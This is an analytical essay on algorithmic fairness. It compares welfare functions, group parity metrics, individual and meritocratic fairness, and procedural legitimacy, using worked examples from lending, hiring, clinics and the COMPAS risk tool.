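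Hu and Chen also show how to compare a classifier with a welfare function, by finding the weights a planner would have to put on people's utilities to choose the same allocation. If an extra unit of some divisible benefit would raise one person's utility by 4 and another's by 1, a planner who is content with the present division must give the second person four times the weight. In general, person i's weight is k/mᵢ, where mᵢ is that person's marginal utility from the benefit and k is the same for everyone. People can then debate the priorities implicit in a classifier. But from yes-or-no decisions we can infer only that each approved person's weighted gain is at least as large as each rejected person's, which is not enough to calculate exact weights.

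### Discrimination

The main defence of group metrics is that they can detect discrimination, which anonymous welfare functions miss, as the earlier example of six workers' wages showed. In the clinic example, these functions give C the same score as a policy with the profile (9, 4, 7), which swaps what the second and third neighbourhoods get. But the group gap is 4 under C and 0.5 under the alternative. If the third neighbourhood is home to an ethnic minority that the city has long neglected, many people would find C more objectionable than the alternative.

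Baumann lists real cases that support the defence. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Equalised odds would prohibit this difference in error rates. Austria's public employment service systematically gave lower scores to job seekers who were women, older or disabled, which reduced their access to support.

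These cases are good reasons to compare groups, but weaker reasons to require a gap of zero. A gap may have causes other than discrimination, and a bank can close one by rejecting good applicants from the better-off group, which doesn't help the other group. Someone who thinks inequality between groups is bad in itself, perhaps because it marks some people as inferior, has a stronger reason to close the gap even if that makes some people worse off. A designer who accepts that view could maximise a welfare function subject to a limit on the gap. The clinic would then never choose D over B, and could still avoid policies that leave the minority much worse off than the majority.

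Neither approach helps if the designer measures the wrong thing. Another of Baumann's cases is a widely used American algorithm for finding patients with high medical needs. It used the cost of past care as a proxy for need, which favoured white patients over Black patients. A welfare function calculated from the same costs would have had the same flaw.

### Who should get what

Group metrics become easier to compare once we read them as claims about who should get what benefit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* writes a group's average as

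$$\mu_z = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid C_z\,]$$

where U is a measure of what a person gets and C_z picks out the members of group z whom the metric compares. Most of the metrics above then differ only in these two choices:

| Metric | What counts as a benefit | Whom it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | A favourable decision | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | A favourable decision | People who would repay |
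| Accuracy parity | A correct decision | Everyone |
| Qualification parity | Being able to repay | Everyone |
| Return parity | Total reward over a run | Everyone |

Statistical parity treats every applicant as having the same claim to a loan, while equal opportunity limits that claim to applicants who would repay. Equalised odds compares approval rates between groups separately for applicants who would repay and those who would default. Accuracy parity rests on the assumption that people benefit from correct decisions, so a justified refusal counts as a benefit to the person refused. This assumption may suit medical diagnosis better than lending.

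Equality between the averages is a further choice. A designer could keep U and C_z but maximise the lower average, which would rank B above D. This rule would still rank B and F equally, because both group averages are 6 under B and under F.

Baumann connects fairness criteria to philosophical theories to show the moral choices hidden in their technical form. *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards* uses Blandin and Kash's 2021 proposal to define group metrics by how much a person benefits from a policy, separately from the decision-maker's utility. It treats the decision-maker's utility, people's benefit and the gap in benefit between groups as three objectives, and tries this in a reinforcement learning simulation. Including the amount of benefit as an objective discourages levelling down.

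### When equal rates widen the gap

A 2018 study of lending by Lydia Liu and colleagues is part of the evidence that fairness constraints can harm the groups they should protect. The lending model in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) closely follows theirs. Each person has a credit score that rises after a repayment and falls after a default. In one of Jabbari and Wang's simulations, a repaid loan earns the bank 2 and raises the borrower's score by 2, while a default loses the bank 20 and lowers the score by 10.

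With those numbers, suppose a minority of 100 applicants consists of the following people:

| Number of people | Chance of repaying | Bank's expected gain per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | +0.90 | +1.40 |
| 30 | 87% | −0.86 | +0.44 |
| 40 | 50% | −9.00 | −4.00 |

In the majority, 1,600 applicants have a 95 per cent chance of repaying and 400 have a 50 per cent chance. A bank that maximises profit lends to those 1,600 and to the 30 minority applicants who also have a 95 per cent chance. The minority's average score then rises by 0.42.

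Statistical parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. The bank could lower the majority's rate, but it would lose 20 good loans, worth 18 in profit, for each percentage point. Lending to one more person in the minority costs at most 9, so the bank raises the minority's rate to 80 per cent instead. It now makes 20 loans to borrowers who have only an even chance of repaying, and the minority's average score falls by 0.25. The majority's average score rises by 1.12 with or without the constraint, so the constraint widens the gap between the groups.

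Sixty loans to the minority would have raised the group's average score by 0.55, a better result than with either 30 or 80 loans. More lending helps up to a point, but statistical parity can require lending beyond that point. Jabbari and Wang report that repeatedly enforcing equal opportunity can also widen disparities or leave a group stagnating, and that either statistical parity or equal opportunity may do worse than maximising profit.

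That comparison relies on the assumption that banks are stricter than is good for borrowers, so any loan that is profitable on average also raises scores on average. This assumption might not hold for a bank that profits from high interest despite frequent defaults. Maximising profit could then harm borrowers too, which would weaken the case against the constraint.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used simulations to study such effects over many rounds. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* summarises their work and Liu's as showing that fairness in each round does not guarantee fairness in the long run. Satija and colleagues based their own lending test on D'Amour's.

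### Experiments on hiring and fraud

Cimpean and colleagues tested several fairness metrics at once on two simulated tasks. In one, a firm builds a team of 100 employees from applicants drawn to match the Belgian population, and the metrics compare men with women. In the other, a card company decides which of up to 1,000 payments in a week to check for fraud, and the metrics compare customers from two continents. The system trained for 500,000 steps in each of ten runs, and each fairness score is the sum of the gaps between the two groups at every step.

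In the hiring simulation, policies trained only on performance already treated men and women almost equally. The gap in hiring rates, summed over runs of up to 1,000 steps, was between 1.1 and 8.2, or less than one percentage point per step in a full-length run. Training only for statistical parity lowered the total to about 0.4. The other group metrics were also small, which makes sense if the simulated men and women are similarly qualified.

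The metrics conflicted more in fraud detection, which Cimpean and colleagues attribute to the continents' different rates of fraud. Equal opportunity here means checking the same share of fraudulent payments from each continent. Policies trained only on performance had total gaps between 42 and 143 on this metric. Training for equal opportunity alone reduced the gaps to between 15 and 19, but performance fell from about 200 points below the best score of 906 to between 315 and 463 below it.

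Cimpean and colleagues also trained policies on performance, one group fairness metric and one individual fairness metric together. They describe the loss of performance as minor, but in hiring the best policy for each combination of metrics scored 17 to 21 points below the maximum of 46.5, a loss of roughly 40 per cent. Individual fairness, or the difficulty of learning many trade-offs in one network, may have caused more of this loss than parity between men and women did. Parity probably wasn't the main cause, since policies trained on performance alone nearly achieved it.

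They then biased the firm's reward by adding 0.1 for hiring a man. Policies trained on performance, statistical parity and individual fairness still treated men and women about equally. This suggests that a group metric can protect against a mistake in the reward, at least when the mistake favours one of the groups the metric compares.

### The price of fairness over time

Jabbari and Wang define fairness by how a bank's decisions affect people's circumstances. After those decisions, the gap between two groups' average credit scores must be at most α. The *price of fairness* is the largest share of its profit that the bank could have to give up to meet this limit.

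In a single round, the price can approach 100 per cent as α approaches zero, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose 1 per cent of the first group are good risks, nobody in the second group is, and a loan would harm everyone else. Lending to the good risks would raise the first group's average and widen the gap. If the gap is already at the limit, a bank that avoids harmful loans can't lend to anyone.

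Over many rounds, the bank can afford to lend to people who are unprofitable today but whose scores would rise on average with loans, like the 30 people with an 87 per cent chance of repaying. In Jabbari and Wang's investment policy, the bank lends to everyone whose score is expected to rise, and stops lending to anyone who defaults. Almost everyone who gets loans eventually reaches the top score and becomes profitable. Over a long enough period, the early losses are a negligible share of the total, so the price of fairness falls close to zero.

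The proof needs strong assumptions. People who qualify for loans must hardly ever default, and each success must cut their risk of default by at least two thirds. A second version of the proof drops these conditions but lets the bank observe several loans to each person before it updates their score. In both versions, people never get loans if borrowing would lower their scores, and the permitted gap, α, must be large enough to allow for them. If half of a group are in this position and have an average score of 40 out of 100, α must be at least 20. The result therefore applies to inequality among people whom the bank can help by lending.

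Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people for 100 rounds. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit or two policies that limited the gap in each round, even though repayment rates didn't satisfy one of the proof's assumptions. But the groups' average scores started at 90 and 70 out of 100, so most people were probably already reasonable risks.

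### When rejected people's outcomes are unknown

A bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. This problem of *selective labels* makes several group metrics hard to measure. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that checking fairness only among approved applicants isn't enough. For equal opportunity, this check is useless. The approval rate among approved people who repay is by definition 100 per cent in every group, so the measured gap is always zero.

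The bank could train a model to predict the missing outcomes, but the model's errors distort the result. For qualification parity, the measured gap is

$$\tilde{\Delta}_t = \Delta_t + (r_1 e_1 - r_0 e_0)$$

where r is a group's rejection rate and e is the model's average error on the people whom the bank rejects. If the bank rejects half of one group and overestimates their chance of repaying by 10 percentage points, the group's measured average is 5 points too high. That could hide a real gap of 5 points. To keep the true gap below ω, it is enough to keep both the measured gap and the distortion below ω/2.

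The paper's algorithm, SELLF, therefore has an incentive to accept some people whose outcomes are uncertain, because this improves its predictions and reduces its reliance on them. The table compares SELLF with three other methods: one trained only on reward; ELBERT, which checks fairness only among approved people; and a fairness method with access to everyone's true outcome. Another version of SELLF always rejects applicants whose chance of acceptance would be below 25 per cent. The fairness criterion is equal opportunity in the lending task and qualification parity in the school admissions task, with a target gap of 0.05 in both. Gains are the final resources minus the initial 1,000, averaged over ten runs.

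| Method | Lending: gap | Lending: gain | School: gap | School: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.38 | 625 | 0.15 | 220 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 630 | 0.18 | 211 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.12 | 132 |
| SELLF with automatic rejections | 0.05 | 326 | 0.14 | 158 |
| True outcomes visible | 0.05 | 157 | 0.12 | 69 |

ELBERT hardly differed from the reward-only method in lending, as one would expect if it always measured a gap of zero. SELLF met the target, but its gain was about 60 per cent smaller than the reward-only method's, or about 50 per cent smaller in the version with automatic rejections. This loss is far larger than the negligible one in Jabbari and Wang's theorem, but the two results concern different gaps. Jabbari and Wang compare average credit scores and allow an initial period of investment, while the lending simulation requires nearly equal approval rates among good applicants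 at every step.

In the school task, the system chooses students for a programme that prepares them for an exam, and the gap is the difference between the groups' chances of passing. No method reached the target, because students' starting points strongly influence their results. But the disadvantaged group's chance of passing rose under every method, and rose most under SELLF.

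## Treating similar people alike and rewarding merit

A system can treat groups equally on average and still be unfair to individuals. A college could meet statistical parity by vetting majority applicants carefully and admitting the same proportion of minority applicants at random, which would be unfair to the strongest minority applicants it rejected. *Individual fairness* requires a system to treat any two people alike if they are alike in the relevant respects. *Meritocratic fairness* also compares pairs, but by each option's value to the decision-maker.

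### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the old maxim about like cases into a formula. A function d(x, y) gives the distance between two people for the task at hand, from near 0 for people who are very similar to near 1 for people who are very different. A classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures the gap between two people's probabilities. Individual fairness requires that

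$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x, y) \quad \text{for every pair of people } x, y$$

Mathematicians call this a *Lipschitz condition*. If there are only two outcomes, D can be the difference between two people's chances of the better one. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a poorer family, but the metric ignores wealth, so the distance between them is only 0.01. If their chances of admission are 90 and 70 per cent, the college breaks the condition because the gap of 0.2 is larger than 0.01.

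The condition also rules out most cut-offs. Suppose test scores run from 0 to 100 and each point counts as a distance of 0.01. If a college admits only applicants with 60 or more points, and admits all of them, the chance of admission jumps from 0 to 100% between 59 and 60 points. To be individually fair, the college could let the chance rise by at most one percentage point per point scored. Two nearly identical applicants would then have nearly identical chances, but one might get in and the other not, so this is a form of *ex ante* fairness.

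Within these limits, the operator may pursue its own aims. Dwork and colleagues use a linear programme to find the classifier that minimises the operator's loss among those that meet the condition. With a metric for creditworthiness, for instance, one advertiser could target people with good credit and another people with bad credit. Two people are enough to demonstrate a violation. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that every notion of individual fairness should allow any violation to be demonstrated with finite evidence.

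### Who measures similarity

Dwork and colleagues would ideally use a metric that expresses the truth about who is similar or, failing that, society's best approximation, which should be public and open to revision. They expect that a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they admit that justifying access to such a metric is among the hardest parts of their approach. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018), which applies the idea to decisions made over time, points out that it is unclear which attributes are relevant, how much each should count, and which to ignore. Better data might not settle these questions, because similarity is, according to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), an "essentially contested" concept, which people understand differently in different contexts.

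One option is to ask a fair-minded arbiter who is similar to whom, as *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes. To limit the number of questions, the method estimates distances from a few representative people and extends the result to people the arbiter has not seen. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe another method in which a judge only has to point out violations after they happen. They note that such methods assume the judges' answers all fit some underlying metric, which real people's answers may not.

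### Fleisher's objections

A college that rejects everybody satisfies the Lipschitz condition, since it treats all applicants identically. Fleisher thinks capable applicants could still rightly complain of unfairness, and so could defendants if a court's risk tool raised everyone's score by the same arbitrary amount. A defender of the condition might reply that these decisions are wrong for reasons other than unfairness. Broome's purely comparative notion of fairness supports this reply, at least for applicants with equal claims. Fleisher answers that "unfair" seems the right word for the complaint, and that a notion of fairness that permits such decisions is less useful for making machine learning ethical. Either way, a designer needs another condition to rule out treating everyone badly.

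Human arbiters raise a different problem because they may share prejudices. Averaging many people's judgements removes random errors but not shared biases. Fleisher finds no explicit reply to this in the literature and suggests checking the results with group metrics, which can reveal biases that show up only in aggregate.

Fleisher also argues that individual fairness is a circular definition of fairness, because choosing the metric requires already knowing what is fair. Suppose one university's system learns to prefer white applicants because racism at the university and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university's system adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and less access to preparation. Each system can satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a suitable metric, so the condition cannot show which university is fair. The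 best reply is that the metric gathers many moral judgements in one place and lets us check decisions against them. Fleisher accepts this use for individual fairness but denies that it justifies the definition. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) likewise treats individual fairness as a tool for implementing fairness once somebody has defined it.

Finally, some values may have no common measure. Suppose an admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and raises her score from 1300 to 1320, and the committee still cannot decide. If the two had been equally close to the ideal applicant before, the extra 20 points would have put Claire ahead. Fleisher concludes that no numerical distance can represent the committee's values. A ranking that leaves some pairs unordered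 might represent them better, but it would place weaker limits on how the college treats people.

This last objection seems weaker than the others because a Lipschitz condition only limits how differently a college may treat two people. A metric could place Claire 0.01 closer to the ideal after the second test, and the college would still not have to prefer her to Bridget.

### Never favouring a worse option

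Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, avoid the need for a separate metric by using the decision-maker's expected reward. In their bandit problem, each of k arms can stand for a population of applicants, such as an ethnic group. If μᵢ is the expected reward of arm i and π_t(i) is the probability of choosing it in round t, then with high probability the learner must satisfy

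$$\pi_t(i) > \pi_t(j) \ \text{ only if } \ \mu_i > \mu_j \quad \text{in every round, for every pair of arms}$$

An operator who knew the expected rewards could comply by always choosing the best arm and breaking ties at random, but a learner does not know them and may not favour an arm on a guess. Suppose its data show that the expected reward of arm A lies between 0.6 and 0.8, B between 0.5 and 0.65, C between 0.4 and 0.55, and D between 0.1 and 0.3. A is certainly better than C, but B might be as good as A, and C might be as good as B, so the learner has to give all three the same chance and can safely drop only D.

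This caution slows learning. With k arms, an ordinary learner needs a number of rounds proportional to k before it can guarantee better than trivial regret, while a fair one needs a number proportional to k³. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can do better. Doubling the number of arms therefore means twice as many rounds for an ordinary learner and eight times as many for a fair one.

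Learning fairly can take many more rounds when the learner also sees each applicant's features. If the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of features. The number can be exponential if people repay only when several unknown conditions all hold, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no previous default.

### A chain that takes exponential time

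Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the rule to Markov decision processes. They judge an action by Q\*(s, a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A fair learner must satisfy, with high probability,

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \ \Rightarrow \ \pi_t(a \mid s) \ge \pi_t(a' \mid s)$$

A rule based on immediate rewards would have forbidden useful investments. For example, a firm might lose some productivity at first by hiring people from unfamiliar backgrounds but end up with a stronger pool of applicants.

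The rule applies in every round, including while the system is learning. Jabbari and colleagues argue that a system allowed to be unfair during learning could badly mistreat the people it learns on. Cousins and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, does not cover exploratory actions.

A simple example shows how expensive this protection can be:

1. There are n states in a row. In each state, one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state pays 0.5, except that the last may pay either 0.5 or 1.
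2. If the last state pays 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere, so a fair learner must choose each with probability 1/2 for ever.
3. If it pays 1, moving forward is better. But the learner sees exactly the same rewards in both cases until it reaches the last state, so until then it must toss a fair coin in this case too.
4. To reach the last state, it has to move forward n − 1 times in a row, because any other choice sends it back to the start.

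With 21 states, a learner free to keep moving forward would reach the last state in 20 steps. The fair learner needs about 2.1 million on average, and each additional state roughly doubles that number. With n states and k actions, only one of which moves forward, the time grows in proportion to kⁿ. An ordinary learner can find a near-optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in n.

### Two relaxations

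Jabbari and colleagues consider two ways to relax the rule. *Approximate-choice fairness* lets the learner choose a worse action with a probability at most α higher than that of a better one. *Approximate-action fairness* puts no limit on this difference in probability, provided the worse action's long-term reward is at most α lower.

| Condition | What it forbids | Time to learn a nearly optimal policy |
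|---|---|---|
| Exact fairness | Favouring any worse action | At least of order kⁿ |
| Approximate-choice fairness | Giving a worse action a probability more than α higher | At least of order (k/(1 + kα))ⁿ |
| Approximate-action fairness | Favouring an action worth over α less | Polynomial in n, but roughly exponential in 1/(1 − γ) |

Approximate-choice fairness hardly helps. With α = 0.1 and two actions, the learner is allowed to move forward 55 per cent of the time, but it still needs about 350,000 steps on average to get through the 21 states. Approximate-action fairness helps more. The learner only has to detect differences larger than α, and discounting makes very distant rewards too small to matter, so it needs to look only a limited number of steps ahead, however long the chain is.

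Their algorithm, *Fair-E3*, adapts the same older method that Cousins and colleagues' E4 does. In unfamiliar states, it chooses actions uniformly at random until it can estimate the long-term reward of each one. In familiar states, it takes only actions that are close to the best, either to explore further or to collect reward.

The time the algorithm needs still includes a factor of k to the power 1/(1 − γ), and Jabbari and colleagues prove that some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable. With two actions (k = 2), this factor is about 1,000 for γ = 0.9 but about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore little use in practice for systems that plan far ahead.

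### Calibrated fairness

In *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) criticize meritocratic fairness for letting a decision-maker always choose a group that is only slightly better on average, and for letting the decision-maker choose at random when one group is much better. They first propose *smooth fairness*, which adapts the Lipschitz condition to arms by requiring that arms with similar reward distributions have similar chances of being chosen. Giving all arms equal chances would satisfy this, so they add *calibrated fairness*, which requires the system to choose each arm with the probability that its reward would be the highest.

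In their example, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, while arm 2 gives 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The average reward is 1 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2, so meritocratic fairness permits choosing arm 1 every time. Calibrated fairness requires choosing arm 1 60 per cent of the time and arm 2 40 per cent, which lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.92.

Calibration does not depend on how much better the winning arm is. If arm 2 paid 100 instead of 2, its average would be 40, but the calibrated system would still choose arm 1 60 per cent of the time. Meritocratic fairness would forbid this, since arm 1 is now much worse on average.

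No learner can be perfectly calibrated from the start, so Liu and colleagues measure how far the arms' chances of being picked fall short of their calibrated values, summed over T rounds. Their algorithm first explores the arms uniformly. It then samples a reward for each arm from its current estimate of that arm's reward distribution and picks the arm with the highest sample. With k arms and rewards of 0 or 1, the total shortfall grows at most as (kT)^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

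### Useful to whom?

Meritocratic fairness is based on people's value to the operator, while welfare functions and theories of distributive justice start from what happens to the people affected. In Jabbari and colleagues' hiring example, the reward is the firm's productivity, and the fairness rule stops the firm from targeting one population over another if both would bring it similar long-term benefits.

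Suppose a clinic earns a reward of 1 for each appointment that a patient keeps. Patients from the first neighbourhood keep 95 per cent of their appointments, and patients from the third keep 90 per cent because their bus is unreliable. If today's choice has no later effects, meritocratic fairness permits the clinic to give every slot to the first neighbourhood. It also permits giving both neighbourhoods an equal chance, but forbids giving the third a higher chance, even if its patients are much sicker. The rule therefore permits any inequality that favours the more productive group, and can prohibit an attempt to correct it.

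Jabbari and colleagues prove that some optimal policy is exactly fair and that every optimal policy is approximate-action fair. The fairness rule therefore restricts how a system learns but does not require the operator to give up any reward once learning is over. By contrast, Joseph and colleagues point out that Dwork and colleagues' condition matters only when it conflicts with what the operator wants.

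Choosing every action at random is also fair under this rule. Jabbari and colleagues call the definition weakly meritocratic because it never requires a system to favour the better option. They admit that it allows "conditional discrimination", in which a firm favours group A's applicant whenever that applicant is better but tosses a coin whenever group B's applicant is better.

A designer could replace the operator's reward with the total benefit to everyone affected. The rule would then protect whoever adds most to that total, as utilitarianism does. In the earlier example of two patients who share a nurse's time, it would forbid favouring the patient who gains less from each hour, whatever the reason. What counts as fair under the rule therefore depends on the reward. *Measurement and Fairness* objects that calling this reward "quality" hides how contested the idea is.

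### Desert

Meritocratic fairness differs from the political philosopher David Miller's version of the idea that people should get what they deserve, in which people deserve economic rewards in proportion to the value of what they contribute. If two workers contribute 100 and 99, they deserve nearly equal pay on his view, but meritocratic fairness would let a firm give everything to the first. It would also let the firm give equal chances to workers who contribute 100 and 10.

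Contribution is also something a person has already done, while Q\* is a forecast of what the firm will gain. That forecast can depend on facts that an applicant deserves neither credit nor blame for, such as how the hire would affect later applications. Miller also restricts desert to certain relationships, such as employment. He thinks distribution should follow need within close communities and equality among citizens.

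Fred Feldman's 2016 theory is even further from basing desert on productivity. Feldman thinks that economic justice consists in people getting what they deserve from their country, and that people can deserve something because they need it. On that view, the sicker patients at the clinic might deserve the slot more.

Someone may accept that productive people deserve more but doubt that a firm's data show who those people are. Fleisher objects that oppression affects how merit is distributed in real societies, so a method that rewards merit is likely to reproduce existing bias. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022) respond in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* by comparing each candidate only with others from the same group. A candidate who would outperform 90 per cent of their own group ranks above a candidate from another group who would outperform 80 per cent of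 theirs, even if the second would be more productive. Roemer's method makes the same comparison, treating rank within a type as a measure of effort.

If one candidate from each group applies in every round, and the candidates' rewards are independent and vary continuously, this rule chooses each group equally often. It achieves demographic parity without random selection, and Grazzi and colleagues consider random selection unfair to candidates who worked for their qualifications. The rule suits cases where rewards are not comparable, such as citation counts in different disciplines. It is harder to justify when the groups' rewards are comparable and differ for reasons unrelated to injustice.

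### Horizontal equity

Economists call their version of treating like cases alike *horizontal equity*. It requires a tax system to treat people in equal positions equally. In 1976 Martin Feldstein interpreted this to mean that two people who are equally well off without a tax should be equally well off with it, and that the tax should not reverse which of two people is better off.

Joseph and colleagues mention a weaker rule, close to horizontal equity, that requires equal chances only for arms with exactly equal expected rewards. But their rule compares people by their value to the operator, while Feldstein compares them by their own welfare. Horizontal equity requires more than anonymity. If two people started out equal, (10, 1) and (1, 10) both violate horizontal equity, while anonymity only requires a welfare function to rank the two outcomes equally.

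In 1989 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow questioned why people's positions before a tax should have any moral weight. If those positions are unjust, preserving their order may preserve the injustice. Fleisher's argument about the metric is similar, since both writers ask what makes the starting comparison fair.

### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that the two kinds of fairness conflict. Suppose a model's scores differ between two groups, and a designer adjusts them as little as possible to achieve statistical parity. The adjustment has to depend on group membership, so two people with the same original score but from different groups can get different results. If the metric ignores group membership, the distance between these two people is zero, and any difference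 in treatment breaks the Lipschitz condition.

In the earlier lending example, the bank could approve equal numbers from each group only by rejecting some applicants who would repay and approving others who would default. It could avoid this conflict by treating everyone identically, but then it couldn't select the applicants who are likely to repay.

The size of the conflict depends on how different the groups are. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the *earthmover distance*, the smallest average distance by which members of one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. If the distance is 0.2, the groups' approval rates under an individually fair classifier can differ by up to 20 percentage points. If it is close to zero, individual fairness guarantees near parity. When it is large, Dwork and colleagues suggest imposing parity and treating similar people as similarly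 as parity allows, which they call "fair affirmative action".

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that no conflict of principle lies behind these results. In his view, people who seem to disagree about the two kinds of fairness usually disagree about why the groups differ. Each explanation supports both an individual and a group measure:

| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
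|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people's features as they are | *Equal calibration*: a given score means the same chance of success in each group |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust features for the disadvantage | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college believes that discrimination lowers test scores in group A by an average of 100 points. It can count a score of 1500 from group A as similar to 1600 from group B, or it can require equal admission rates. Under either policy, an applicant from group B may lose a place to someone with a lower raw score. That applicant has grounds for complaint only if the college is wrong about the discrimination. Fairness measures of the same kind can also conflict, as equal calibration and equal false alarm rates do for tools that predict reoffending.

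Binns's argument and the formal proof are compatible, because the proof assumes a metric that ignores group membership and Binns questions that assumption. But his table covers only the two extremes. If discrimination explains 60 points of the 100-point gap and choices explain the rest, a metric that adds 60 points still conflicts with full parity. Adding the same number of points for everyone in group A also helps members who had every advantage. So agreement about what caused the gap would reduce the conflict but not always remove it.

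Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite Binns and another proposal that traces some trade-offs to biased data. Most of the methods they review still try to balance the two kinds of fairness, often by adding a penalty for each to the model's prediction error. They find little guidance on how heavily to weight the penalties, and most tests use the same few datasets.

Another approach applies group metrics to a very large number of overlapping subgroups. Chouldechova and Roth consider this promising because it needs no similarity metric and protects people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. But it guarantees fairness only on average within each subgroup, so it has the same weaknesses as group fairness, on a smaller scale.

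Some people want a decision-maker to consider each case on its own, which Binns calls *individual justice*. A model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition does not do this, because it gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features and so treats them as a very small group. Individual justice would require someone who can consider facts about an applicant that the model does not record. Binns suggests that anyone who wants it should reconsider whether to use machine learning for the decision at all.

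## Who decides what counts as fair

A designer who has compared definitions of fairness must still choose one, and the people affected can question the designer's right to do so. Cousins and colleagues hold that algorithm designers should optimise a welfare function supplied by others, rather than dictate what fairness means. Ideally, in their view, society, government, the affected groups and political philosophers would agree on this function. Their learning guarantee still holds if the welfare function changes, so society can later revise its choice.

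This division of labour assumes that somebody has already decided what counts as fair. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues, 2021) points out that welfare economists rarely explain where a planner's weights come from. A vote might not produce a fair rule. If each of the clinic's three neighbourhoods votes for the policy that gives it the most, policy A wins by two to one, even though it leaves the third neighbourhood with 1 out of a possible 10. People would also have to agree on how to vote, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem for the "constitutions" of written principles that guide the training of some language models.

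### Power over the objective

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that the leading fairness metrics take the operator's objective for granted. Many of these metrics compare people of equal "merit", which in practice means whatever the operator wants to maximise. A firm that predicted productivity perfectly and hired only for profit would satisfy these metrics by definition, whatever caused the differences in productivity.

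They show that a change can satisfy such a metric while increasing inequality. Suppose 100 people apply to a firm, and half of them belong to a group that starts with an advantage worth 1, such as family wealth. A job is also worth 1 to each applicant, and half of each group would be productive. A subsidy leads the firm to hire everyone from the disadvantaged group and the productive half of the other. If the government ends the subsidy, the firm hires only the productive half of each group. The firm now satisfies *predictive parity*, because its hires from both groups are equally productive on average. But 25 people in the disadvantaged group drop from 1 to 0, and no applicant gains.

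Kasy and Abebe find a similar tension in records of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They compare the actual scores, on a ten-point scale, with two hypothetical alternatives. The first lowers Black defendants' scores by one point and raises white defendants' scores by one point. The second gives the highest score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the lowest to everyone else.

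| Scores | Share of high scorers who reoffended (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) | Days separating the top and bottom quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for race | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 | 24 |
| Actual | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves from the top row to the bottom, but the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the first row and the second. Perfect prediction does not narrow the gap, and it makes individuals' jail terms far more unequal. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that the scores of defendants with the same recorded features differ only by chance.

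A welfare function would reflect these inequalities, but someone has to choose the function. Kasy and Abebe therefore also ask who owns the data and who picks the algorithm and its objective. To measure power, they infer welfare weights from decisions, much as Hu and Chen do for classifiers. Suppose a training program admits Ben and rejects Ann, who would benefit twice as much at the same cost. This decision implies that the program gives Ben more than twice the welfare weight it gives Ann.

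Kasy and Abebe propose such weights as one measure of people's effective social power. The measure can mislead because people can be favoured without having a say. For example, a charity may give great weight to children who have no influence over its decisions. A low weight may also reflect a bad forecast of how much someone would benefit.

### What a fair process adds

Political theorists distinguish a just result from a *legitimate* decision, one made by somebody with the right to make it. Voters whose party loses an election may think the result was a mistake and still accept the new government's authority. *Procedural justice* concerns the process, including whether people can present their case, learn the reasons for a decision and challenge it.

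In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes three ways a process can relate to a fair result. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, the process reliably produces the equal slices that we already consider fair. A criminal trial also has a correct result, convicting only the guilty, but no procedure guarantees it. With a series of fair bets, there is no independent standard for the result, so any result is fair. Maximising an agreed welfare function is like cutting the cake. When people disagree about the welfare function, they have no shared standard for the result, so more depends on whether they can accept the process.

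Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that even if journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS risk scores, detaining people for crimes they might commit could still be unjust, and defendants could still be unable to understand or contest their scores. Narayanan traces many harms to a lack of protections such as the ability to understand and contest decisions. In one case, Dutch officials used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the whole cabinet resigned over the resulting scandal.

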